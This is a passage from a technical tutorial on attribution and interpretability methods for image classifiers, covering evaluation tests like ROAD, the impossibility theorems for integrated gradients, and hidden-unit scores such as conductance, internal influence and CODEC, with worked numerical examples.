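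Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR evaluates a series of new networks, so its results depend more on which features matter in the dataset than on the network being explained. Suppose a network recognises boats by the water around them, and a heatmap correctly highlights the water. If we remove the water from every picture, a new network can learn to recognise the boats themselves and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct heatmap a low score.

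ROAD avoids retraining the network by filling each gap with an estimate based on the surrounding pixels, plus some noise, which makes the altered images look more like ordinary photographs. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, used ROAD to test SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the network's output. SEAMS repeatedly adjusts a mask over the image, replacing the hidden parts with blurred and distorted copies of the same picture and penalising masks that leave too much visible.

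They kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest, filled in the rest, and measured the average probability that a ViT-B/16 gave the class:

| Method | Class probability with 10% of pixels kept |
|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0% |
| Gradient × input | 27.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3% |

The results varied between images, with standard deviations of 24 to 35 percentage points. SmoothGrad did worst on this test, although people had found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. However, gradients measure sensitivity, and a pixel can have a large gradient even if it is not enough to identify the object. SEAMS has an advantage because it searches for pixels that are enough to identify the object, and the test measures whether they are.

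The test can also penalise a method for being selective. Running SEAMS for 500 steps instead of 50 lowered its result from 79.6% to 73.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search leaves fewer pixels in the mask, so fewer of the pixels in the 10% have a meaningful rank.

Masks from repeated runs on the same ViT-S/16 had an average overlap of 0.62, compared with 0.13 between masks from that network and those from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. This suggests that the masks depend on the network and not just on the image.

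In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also search for important parts of the image by running the network on altered copies. They divide the image into 64 regions. A greedy search tries each region in turn, keeps the one that raises the class probability most, and repeats this with the remaining regions. On images that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, the search had an insertion area of 0.841 and a deletion area of 0.130, but it needed about 4,080 runs of the network per image.

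The TRACE method first finds a good starting set of regions by sampling many sets of a fixed size, keeping the best ones, and sampling more like them. Starting the greedy search from the best set increased the insertion area to 0.848 and reduced the number of runs to about 3,730, but it worsened the deletion area, raising it to 0.142. The two tests can disagree because regions that are sufficient for a high score may not be necessary for it. For example, either of two dogs in a picture may be enough for a high probability of "dog", so neither is necessary.

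Gu and colleagues argue that search is a better basis for faithful explanations than Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, because it directly optimises quantities related to faithfulness. Search measures the effects of large changes, which gradients only estimate. But a search that raises the class probability on partly hidden images will naturally do well on insertion, so a high insertion score is weak independent evidence that its explanations are faithful. The search may also find combinations of regions that raise the probability mainly because the network responds unusually to hidden areas.

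### The cat that VGG-16 classed as an airliner

Tiny changes to Selvaraju and colleagues' picture of a cat and a dog made VGG-16 classify it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell from 0.2 to about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat.

The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" does not explain why the network predicted "airliner". By the softmax formula, a probability ratio of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ means that the "tiger cat" score was about 37 points below the "airliner" score. Grad-CAM uses only the "tiger cat" score, so its map contains no information about this gap. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret the map as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable if one wants to find the cat.

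In the randomisation tests, a map that stayed the same when the network changed was a bad sign. Here, the map stayed similar when the prediction changed, and Selvaraju and colleagues count this in its favour. Whether they are right depends on what happened to the "tiger cat" score. If that score barely changed and "airliner" overtook it, a faithful method should produce a similar map. If the score collapsed, the map fails to reflect an important change. The published probabilities don't show which happened, because they also depend on the other classes' scores.

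The map for "airliner" is more relevant to the prediction, and it highlights the background. The altered pixels there may have caused the error, but the map alone does not establish this. One could test it by restoring the original background and checking whether the network still predicts "airliner". Conversely, people can alter heatmaps without changing the predictions.

### The impossibility results

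Researchers often prefer integrated gradients to the plain gradient because it satisfies completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this property can make a method less useful for predicting how a network will respond to a change. The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

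A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0. By completeness, its attribution must be $F(1) - F(0)$, whatever the function does between or beyond these points. Here are three functions with $F(0) = 0$ and $F(1) = 1$:

| Function | Attribution | Gradient at 1 | Effect of raising the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
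| Rises to 3 at $x = 0.5$, then falls steadily | 1 | −4 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | No change |

The attribution is 1 in every case, so it doesn't show whether raising the pixel's value would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient distinguishes all three. The example extends to images with many pixels because, by linearity, each pixel's attribution in a sum of such functions is the same as if it were alone.

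The theorem requires that the pixel can vary within some range around its current value, that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range, and that the possible networks include enough piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the last requirement. Under these conditions, networks that respond in opposite ways to a change in the pixel can have exactly the same attributions.

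Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on how reliably anyone can use the attributions to decide, for example, whether a network's output rises or falls with a pixel. The worst-case probability of being right about a rising network and the worst-case probability of being right about a falling one can't add up to more than 1, the same total as for a coin toss. Similarly, a zero attribution doesn't mean that the network ignores a feature. They cite an analysis of clinical trials that treated eligibility rules with attributions near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

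The result does not cover saliency maps, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, because they do not satisfy completeness for the input pixels. These methods can still be unreliable for some purposes, since gradients can mispredict the effects of large changes.

The theorem also concerns the worst case over all possible networks, and training may rarely produce networks like those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore analysed average performance for a class of polynomials and ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including images. They found that complete and linear methods can fail on average too. One needs further assumptions about the network or the data to predict the effect of a change from an integrated gradients map, but the theorem doesn't show that every such map is misleading.

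One recommended approach is to choose a specific question and answer it by running the network many times. For example, to learn whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, one could vary the watermark in many ways and record how the output changes.

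## Scoring hidden units by their effect on the class score

Just as a heatmap ranks places in an image, the gradient can rank a network's hidden units. This ranking shows which of the network's features, such as a channel that responds to wheels, a class score depends on. Backpropagation already computes these gradients when it computes the gradient for the pixels.

We can split the network at a chosen layer into two parts. The first part, $h$, computes the layer's activations $y$ from the image $x$, and the second part, $g$, computes the output from $y$, so $F(x) = g(h(x))$. The gradient at hidden unit $j$ is $\partial g/\partial y_j$, with the other units in its layer held fixed. In the four-pixel example, splitting after the pooling step gives the gradients at the rise and fall units. The pixel gradient behind a saliency map is the special case where the split comes before the first layer,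 so the activations are the pixels themselves.

Grad-CAM already scores channels this way. Its weight $\alpha^c_k$ is the average gradient over a channel's positions, so one can rank channels by it without drawing a heatmap. As with pixels, the score's sensitivity to a hidden unit differs from the unit's contribution to the score. In the picture of a cat and a dog, the weights for "cat" were 0.5 for the cat channel and −1 for the dog channel, so the score was twice as sensitive to the dog channel, although their contributions, 2 and −2, were equal in size.

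### Five scores for a hidden unit

Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ a baseline image, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 along the straight path between them:

| Score of unit $j$ | Formula |
|---|---|
| Activation | $y_j$ |
| Gradient | $\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}$ |
| Gradient × activation | $y_j\,\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}$ |
| Internal influence | $\displaystyle\int \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,P(x)\,dx$ |
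| Conductance | $\displaystyle\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$ |

The first three scores disagree in the four-pixel example. The rise unit has an activation of 4, a gradient of 2, and a gradient × activation of 8. The fall unit has an activation of 1, a gradient of −3, and a gradient × activation of −3. The fall unit has the larger gradient in magnitude, but the rise unit ranks first on the other two scores. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they can't show that the fall unit counts against class X.

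Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) proposed internal influence in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Internal influence is the gradient of the class score with respect to a hidden unit, averaged over a chosen distribution of images, $P$. If $P$ contains a single image, this is the gradient at that image. Averaging over all pictures of cats shows which units the "cat" score is generally sensitive to. $P$ can also be spread evenly along the path from a baseline to an image, as in integrated gradients.

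The output being explained can vary too. To find out why a network scores "sports car" above "convertible", Leino and colleagues take the gradient of the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of X's score minus Y's score is 1 at the rise unit and −2 at the fall unit.

Averaging has the same drawback here as in SmoothGrad. If a unit has a gradient of 2 in half of the cat pictures and −2 in the other half, its internal influence is zero, although the score depends on it in every picture.

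Leino and colleagues prove that internal influence is the only measure that satisfies their five axioms. One axiom requires that an input's influence in a linear model equal its weight, regardless of the input's value. This axiom requires the measure to capture sensitivity rather than contribution, so the proof can't show which of the two a user should want.

### Deriving conductance from integrated gradients

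In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) measure a hidden unit's contribution to the class score. They start from $\mathrm{IG}_i$, the attribution that integrated gradients gives to pixel $i$.

Suppose that the pixels can affect the output only through a certain hidden layer. By the chain rule, the gradient at a pixel is then a sum over the units in that layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

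Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients splits the pixel's attribution into one part for each unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^j_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The conductance of unit $j$ is the sum of its parts over all pixels, and the conductance of a channel is the sum of its units' conductances.

The conductances of a layer satisfy completeness. Adding them all up gives

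$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^j = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^j_i = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The first step reorders the sums, the second applies the chain rule, and the third uses the completeness of integrated gradients. The proof fails for a layer that information can bypass. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry activations around some layers, so the units in those layers account for only part of the output.

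The two-pixel example had the score $3\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the score is 0.9, and for a black baseline it is 0. On the path between them, the first unit is on throughout, while the second switches on after 62.5% of the way. The parts are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total for the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pixel 2 | −2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
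| Total for the unit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column contains the integrated gradients and the bottom row the conductances. Both add up to the score.

### A cheaper way to compute it

Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to TensorFlow, the software they used, and limited one of their tests to 100 images because the calculation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) found a simpler formula in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. As $\alpha$ increases, each pixel changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the chain rule gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes:

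$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dy_j}{d\alpha} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathrm{Cond}^j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The formula no longer includes the pixels. Conductance multiplies each small change in the unit's activation along the path by the gradient at that point, then adds up the results. In the two-pixel example, unit 1's activation rises from 0 to 0.2 with a gradient of 3, so its conductance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

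With $n$ images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ spaced evenly along the path, the integral becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{Cond}^j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\Big(y_j(x^{(k)}) - y_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the baseline. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which together serve every unit in the layer. Conductance is still slower than methods without a path. In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues needed 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with about 14 seconds for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. They say that processing the images in better batches would reduce the gap.

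### Where the scores disagree

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the scores on three tiny networks, each with one input $x$, one hidden unit $y$ and a baseline of 0. Two of the examples need a correction to work:

- For saturation, let $y = 2x$ and let the output be $\min(y, 1)$, with $x = 1$. The paper has $\max(y, 1)$, which is not flat there.
- For overshoot, let $y = x$ and let the output be $\max(y - 1, 0)$, with $x = 1 + \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. The paper has $1 - \varepsilon$, where the ReLU is off and gradient × activation is zero, so nothing overshoots.
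- For a negative unit, let $y = -x$ and let the output be $y$, with $x = 1$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and internal influence averaged along the path, the scores are:

| | Saturation | Overshoot | Negative unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Activation | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
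| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

In the saturated network, the unit gets its conductance of 1 from the first half of the path, just as the single pixel did with integrated gradients. In the overshoot network, the unit has no effect until it reaches 1. Gradient × activation counts its whole activation, $1 + \varepsilon$, while conductance counts only the $\varepsilon$ above 1.

Conductance matches the change in output in every column because each layer has only one unit, and by completeness that unit must receive the whole change. The examples therefore show why completeness is attractive, but they don't test how conductance divides a change among several units.

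Dhamdhere and colleagues call the internal influence of +1 for the negative unit highly undesirable because the output is −1. The value is correct as a sensitivity, since raising $y$ would raise the output. Leino and colleagues reply along similar lines that they see no reason to demand completeness from a measure of influence. They point out that even in cooperative game theory, where such measures originated, some accepted ones don't satisfy it. They suspect influence and attribution are useful for different purposes.

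### How conductance divides the credit

Other methods also satisfy completeness at a hidden layer. The simplest applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations as if they were pixels, moving them all in a straight line from their baseline values to their final values. The conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019) argues against this with an example. The hidden units are $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, and the output is $\sqrt{y_1} \times y_2$, which equals $x_1 x_2$. When both pixels go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each pixel 1/2. Each unit depends on only one pixel, so one would expect each unit to get 1/2 too.

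Conductance gives exactly this. The straight line through the activations gives 1/3 to $y_1$ and 2/3 to $y_2$. (The paper gives 2/3 for $y_1$, but that is the share of $y_2$.) The methods differ because they pass through different intermediate activations. When the pixels are halfway, at 0.5, the activations are 0.25 and 0.5, a combination the straight line never passes through. Conductance uses only activations that some image on the path produces. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that conductance is the only suitable method.

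Following the network can also have odd results. A pixel on the path from black to a photograph only gets brighter, but a hidden unit may rise and then fall again, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. They give an example of such a path for two inputs, which works equally well for two hidden units whose product is the output:

1. Unit 2 rises from 0 to 1 while unit 1 is 0. The output stays at 0.
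2. Unit 1 rises from 0 to 1. The output rises to 1.
3. Unit 2 falls back to 0. The output falls to 0.

Unit 1 gets a conductance of +1 and unit 2 gets −1. Unit 2 is already off in both the baseline and the image, so switching it off would change neither output. Its conductance comes entirely from the images between those two, so it is not evidence against the class in this image.

Lundstrom and colleagues used the example to correct a claim about integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues had stated that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path as integrated gradients does, satisfy a certain set of axioms. They took the result from economic research on cost sharing, where a cost never falls as demand grows and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall, so the result does not carry over directly. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired it by adding the axiom that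 no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards the image. In the example, the product never falls when either unit rises, yet unit 2 gets an attribution of −1. Conductance at a hidden layer can therefore violate the added axiom.

### Splitting a score layer by layer

Gradient × activation also comes close to completeness in a ReLU network, and the gap has an exact formula. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, which in turn depends on a layer of activations $u_j$:

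$$S_c = \sum_k w_k y_k + b, \qquad y_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j v_{kj} u_j + b_k\Big)$$

The units that are off add nothing, and for the units that are on, the ReLU changes nothing. The score is therefore

$$S_c = \sum_j \Big(\sum_{k\text{ on}} w_k v_{kj}\Big) u_j + \sum_{k\text{ on}} w_k b_k + b$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient at $u_j$, so the first sum is gradient × activation for the lower layer. The rest comes from biases above it. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, repeats this step down through the network to obtain a formula for any layer $l$:

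$$S_c = \sum_j y^{(l)}_j\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial y^{(l)}_j} + \sum_{m > l}\sum_n b^{(m)}_n\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b^{(m)}_n}$$

In the two-pixel example, the hidden units have gradient × activation of 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to the score of 0.9 because no biases come after the hidden units. At the pixels, gradient × input exceeded the score by 0.5, and the second unit's bias term of −0.5 accounts for the difference. The bias also explains the overshoot example, where the unit's gradient × input of $1 + \varepsilon$ and its bias of −1 add up to $\varepsilon$.

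The bias terms can be large in a real network. For a picture of a gazelle, ResNet-50 gave the correct class a score of 18.3, but Grabska-Barwińska found that gradient × activation added up to a negative number in many of its layers. She then gradually reduced the biases to zero while retraining the network, which kept more than 99% of its original performance. Every layer's total then equalled the new score of 20.2. The best heatmaps did not improve, so she concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability. Her tests altered images and measured when the classification changed, so her conclusion applies to heatmaps but not necessarily to ranking units.

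In a network without biases, gradient × activation equals conductance from a baseline of zeros, for the same reason that gradient × input equals integrated gradients. In practice, the difference between gradient × activation and conductance therefore depends on the network's biases and on the baseline.

### Ablating channels one at a time

To test a unit score, researchers often switch off units and measure the effect. DeepMind (2018) describes this approach as inspired by neuroscience, which has long studied what damage does to a brain. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied it to GoogLeNet, also known as Inception, with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten channels with the highest conductance, switched off one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the top class fell. They repeated the process with the other measures and calculated each measure's correlation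 with the drop:

| Measure | Correlation with the drop in score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

They argue that the test artificially favours gradient × activation, because switching off a single channel is much like taking a gradient. They are right that the two are similar, since gradient × activation estimates how much the class score drops when a channel is switched off.

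But the result is artificial only if the question is something other than what would happen without a certain channel. For that question, gradient × activation is preferable because it predicted the effect best and needs just one backward pass. The correlation of 0.92 wasn't guaranteed either, since it would have been lower if many of these channels had been saturated.

The objection is stronger when the goal is to divide a whole score among channels. In the example of two channels whose sum is capped at 1, switching off either one changes nothing, while conductance gives each channel half of the score. A measure that agreed perfectly with these ablations would leave the entire score unexplained. This problem also weakens the test as evidence for conductance, although Dhamdhere and colleagues use it to show that conductance is better than internal influence. Internal influence was bound to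 do badly on the test because it ignores how active a channel is.

The same test on a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews gave correlations of 0.99 for gradient × activation, 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for internal influence. The conference version of the paper leaves out the ablation tests for both networks.

### Ablating several units together

If one-at-a-time ablation favours gradient × activation, its advantage should shrink when many units go at once. Shrikumar and colleagues tried this on a small network for handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from those for a black image, and set them all to their black-image values. They then compared the change in the output with the change that each method predicted by adding up the units' scores:

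| Method | Average error, first convolutional layer | Average error, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Gradient × change in activation did as well as conductance even here. Their errors are so similar that the gradients probably changed little between the black image and the digit. If so, the two methods make the same predictions and this test can't distinguish them. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that gradient × change in activation may not do as well elsewhere, because saturation can distort its scores. DeepLIFT did best and took about as long as computing a single gradient.

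Dhamdhere and colleagues also switched off GoogLeNet's channels cumulatively, starting with the one with the highest conductance. The predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels had been removed. Only three of the 100 photographs required removing more than ten, and none required more than 16. When they instead removed the ten channels with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five photographs.

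This is good evidence that conductance finds channels that matter together. It doesn't show that conductance finds them better than gradient × activation does, because the paper doesn't give the same count for that measure. A count for randomly chosen channels would also help, since some predictions may have been close to changing anyway.

### Selecting channels that identify a class

A channel that matters for many pictures of bananas should help to recognise bananas. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this with four sets of five classes: dog breeds, water vessels and two random selections. They scored every channel on about 30 photographs per class, kept a few of the highest-scoring channels, and trained a simple linear classifier on those alone. The table gives its accuracy on the remaining photographs, about 20 per class, over all four sets:

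| Measure | 5 channels | 10 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 60.45% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 72.50% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 87.79% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Conductance led gradient × activation by 12 percentage points with five channels and by 3 points with 20 channels. There were about 400 test photographs, so the smaller lead amounts to about 14 photographs and could be due to chance. Dhamdhere and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a network that sorts questions by type of answer. With five channels, conductance reached 86.58% accuracy and gradient × activation reached 73.16%.

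The test's weakness is the opposite of ablation's. It shows whether a channel's activations distinguish the classes, but the original network may not use that channel. For example, a channel that responds to waves could help identify boats even if the network ignored it. Conductance did well in this test and fairly well in the ablation test, so neither weakness alone can explain its results.

### Small sets of units for one class

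Leino and colleagues tested internal influence on VGG-16, averaging the gradients over all pictures of a class instead of along a path. When they switched off units in the first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential, the output for the class fell steeply. Ranking the units once for the whole class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each picture. This was not true of pixels ranked by integrated gradients, since objects appear in different places in different pictures. A unit in a fully connected layer can respond to a feature wherever it is.

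They then did the reverse and kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on one class, setting all the others to zero. They call the result an "expert" for that class. Its recall is the share of the class's pictures that it recognises:

| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
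| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best experts chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and as few as 1% of the units could match the original network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to match it. All the experts in the table had a precision of 1, meaning they never assigned the class to a picture of something else.

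Part of the gain is expected, because keeping the units that favour chainsaws and removing most of those that favour other classes makes "chainsaw" a more likely answer. Leino and colleagues also chose the number of units that gave the highest recall, which somewhat inflates the experts' results. But they did the same for activation, so the comparison between the two columns is fair. The experiment supports influence over activation, but it did not test conductance or gradient × activation.

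Internal influence looks better in these results than on GoogLeNet, where five of 100 predictions changed. The choice of layers may explain much of the difference. The GoogLeNet ranking covered channels from nine layers, whose activations can differ greatly in scale, and gradients are large wherever activations are small. Leaving out the activation probably does less harm within a single layer.

Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units of a ResNet-152 by their average conductance over the ImageNet training images. In an early convolutional layer, removing the units with the highest conductance first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing those with the lowest first did less damage than removing units in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there, as one might expect with 1,000 classes to distinguish.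 When they ranked the units by their conductance for pictures of lemons, removing the top units quickly reduced the accuracy on lemons in both layers. The evenness therefore seems to come from averaging over all the classes, each of which depends on some units much more than on others.

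## Tracing a hidden unit's contribution back to pixels and naming what it detects

A high score shows that a hidden unit matters to a class, but not what the unit responds to. A heatmap for the unit can show which pixels affect it in one image. Researchers compare the unit's responses across many images to give it a name, such as "wheel".

### Two heatmaps for one unit

The gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels shows which pixels excite or inhibit the unit in this image. It doesn't depend on any class. Multiplying it by the gradient of the class score with respect to the unit gives the effect that each pixel has on the class through this unit:

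$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

In the two-pixel example, unit 1 computes max(0, $x_1 - x_2$) and unit 2 computes max(0, $x_2 - 0.5$). Let $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, so both units are on. Suppose there are two classes. The score of class A is 3 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2, as before, and the score of class B is −2 × unit 2. The maps, with one value for each pixel, are:

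| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum over the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What excites the unit | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | |
| What it passes on to class A | (3, −3) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) |
| What it passes on to class B | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |

Brightening pixel 2 increases the activation of unit 2, which raises the score of A and lowers the score of B. Unit 1 responds to both pixels but does not affect the score of B.

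By the chain rule, the sums in the last column are the pixel gradients of the two scores if no shortcut skips the layer. If the score of A also included 0.5 × $x_1$ through a shortcut, its gradient would be (3.5, −2), but the two units' contributions would still sum to (3, −2).

For a single unit, the second map is the first multiplied by one number, so only the scale and sign can differ. For a whole channel, the shape can differ too. Suppose a channel detects edges and is active along the outlines of a cat and a dog. The first map marks both outlines. If the "dog" score has a gradient of 1 at the units on the dog and 0 at those on the cat, the second map marks only the dog's outline.

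The second map takes one backward pass. We backpropagate the class score to the layer, set the gradient to zero at every unit except the chosen ones, and continue to the pixels.

Both maps measure sensitivity, whereas the conductance of a single pixel through a unit measures contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues mapped this conductance for GoogLeNet and found channels with high conductance for pictures of several classes. One channel highlighted glare and another highlighted red regions. They displayed the maps by scaling the brightness of the photograph's pixels, so a black pixel would stay black even if its conductance were high.

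### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, apply the same masking to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes back shares of the class score instead of gradients. They divide the score among the channels of a layer, keep the share of one channel, set the others to zero, and continue down to the pixels. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes this much to its input $i$:

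$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the input's value times its weight, and $z_j$ is the sum of these products. In the two-pixel example, unit 1 adds 0.6 to the score of class A, and its value is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Pixel 1 therefore gets 1/0.2 × 0.6 = 3 and pixel 2 gets −0.8/0.2 × 0.6 = −2.4. The two values add up to 0.6, so the map divides the unit's contribution between the pixels.

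People usually find out what a channel detects by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images where the channel has the most relevance to a class, and show only the parts that the channel's heatmap highlights. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. The maps for single channels separated a black eye and a red spot on the head from the dots on the body, and the dots were the most relevant feature. The names "red spot" and "dots" are the researchers' interpretations of the example images.

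Relevance can also distinguish channels that look like duplicates. Several channels in a VGG-16 responded to buttons and had partly similar activation maps. Two that preferred round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while another that preferred keyboard keys did the opposite.

In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which relied on a black border around the image. They asked people whether the border had affected a prediction, with 25 people for each kind of explanation:

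| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time. People who saw integrated gradients did worst but reported the most confidence, about 77%. The participants knew to look for a border, so the study doesn't show that the method would reveal a flaw nobody suspected. The group that did best also saw example images, which may have helped as much as the separate heatmaps.

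### CODEC: groups of channels that contribute together

A network usually recognises a class by combining many channels. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for groups of channels that tend to contribute to the output together. Their method, CODEC, works as follows on ResNet-50:

1. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they calculate how much every hidden unit contributes to the highest class score. They use integrated gradients with 10 steps. The formula is the same as conductance, although they credit it to a 2019 study of the retina.
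2. They add up the positive contributions within each channel, which gives one number per channel for each image.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and reconstructs each image's list of contributions from just a few of them. Each pattern, called a mode, is a set of weights on the channels. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels.
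4. They correlate the strength of each mode with the class labels, which the autoencoder never received.

On average, the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions. In the middle layers, the modes correlated more strongly with classes than modes learned from activations did.

At every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and more so in deeper layers. In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions usually had large negative ones too. This link weakened with depth, so deep channels tended to be more consistent in either raising or lowering the output.

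To test the modes, Melander and colleagues chose the mode that correlated best with a class and switched off its highest-weighted channels. Switching off 2% of the channels, taken from the two modes that correlated best with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows but not other classes. Similar interventions in layers 12 to 15 removed or preserved the ability to recognise dogs of any breed. Across a sample of classes, removing a class took fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. The interventions became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks.

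This is good evidence that contributions identify the channels a class depends on better than activations do. The comparison doesn't include the simpler option of ranking channels by their average contribution to the class, so it doesn't show how much the grouping adds. The test images also came from the set used to learn and select the modes, which probably makes both kinds of mode look somewhat better than they would on new images.

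To show what a mode responds to, Melander and colleagues backpropagate the class output through only the mode's main channels and multiply the result by the pixel values. Two modes associated with violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, even in photographs from other classes.

These maps use gradient × input, although the modes were selected with integrated gradients. Conductance maps would need a backward pass for every unit at each step, whereas the units' total scores need only one pass per step. The paper states that the values in a mode's map add up to its contribution, but this is true only if both are computed by the same method. In the two-pixel example, gradient × input gives unit 2 a map of (0, 0.8) for class A, but the unit's conductance is 0.3. The published maps also omit negative values and have greatly increased contrast, so they show only where a mode's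 strongest positive evidence lies.

Calculating the contributions for 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took 4.1 hours for all the images. A version of activation × gradient took 1.3 hours, and training an autoencoder took 3 to 7 minutes per layer.

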